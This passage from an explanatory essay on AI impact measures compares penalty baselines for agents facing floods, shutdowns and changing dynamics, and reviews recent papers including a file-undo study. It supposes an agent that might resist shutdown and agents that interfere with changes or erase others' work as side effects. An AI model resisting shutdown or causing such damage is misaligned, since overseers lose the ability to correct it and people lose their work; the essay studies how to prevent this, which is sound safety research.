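Both formulas treat the flood and the shutdown the same way, as changes that will reduce what the agent can reach unless it intervenes. The penalty on gains helps when people have chosen the change, but it does harm when the change is an accident they would like to prevent. Reachability doesn't distinguish these cases, so the designer has to, for example by making flood protection part of the task. Where that isn't possible, a penalty on gains is probably the safer choice for an agent that might resist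 shutdown, even though the agent will sometimes let a flood wash away a bridge.

### Tests and recent work

No published test of an impact measure under drifting dynamics appears to exist. The conveyor belts in the gridworlds move the same way throughout, so the state changes by itself but the transition function doesn't. *NS-Gym* (2025) provides simulated tasks in which the dynamics do change, such as controlling a pendulum whose mass changes without warning. Researchers could use it to measure how often an outdated baseline leads an agent to interfere or lets it do damage without penalty.

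Recent papers still use the older baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, because a starting-state baseline might penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the whole state. The single-step version defines doing nothing as leaving the world unchanged. A flood during that step would therefore count as the agent's impact, and preventing the flood could lower the penalty.

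In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight on a similar penalty after each outcome. This limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes even when conditions change, but it doesn't correct an outdated baseline.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluation, not in training. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways to undo an agent's change to a file after somebody else had also edited it. Restoring the saved original erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test file. The file was then exactly as the agent had found it, so a penalty for differing from the starting state would have been zero.

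A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that a list of reversible actions can become outdated when the tools change.
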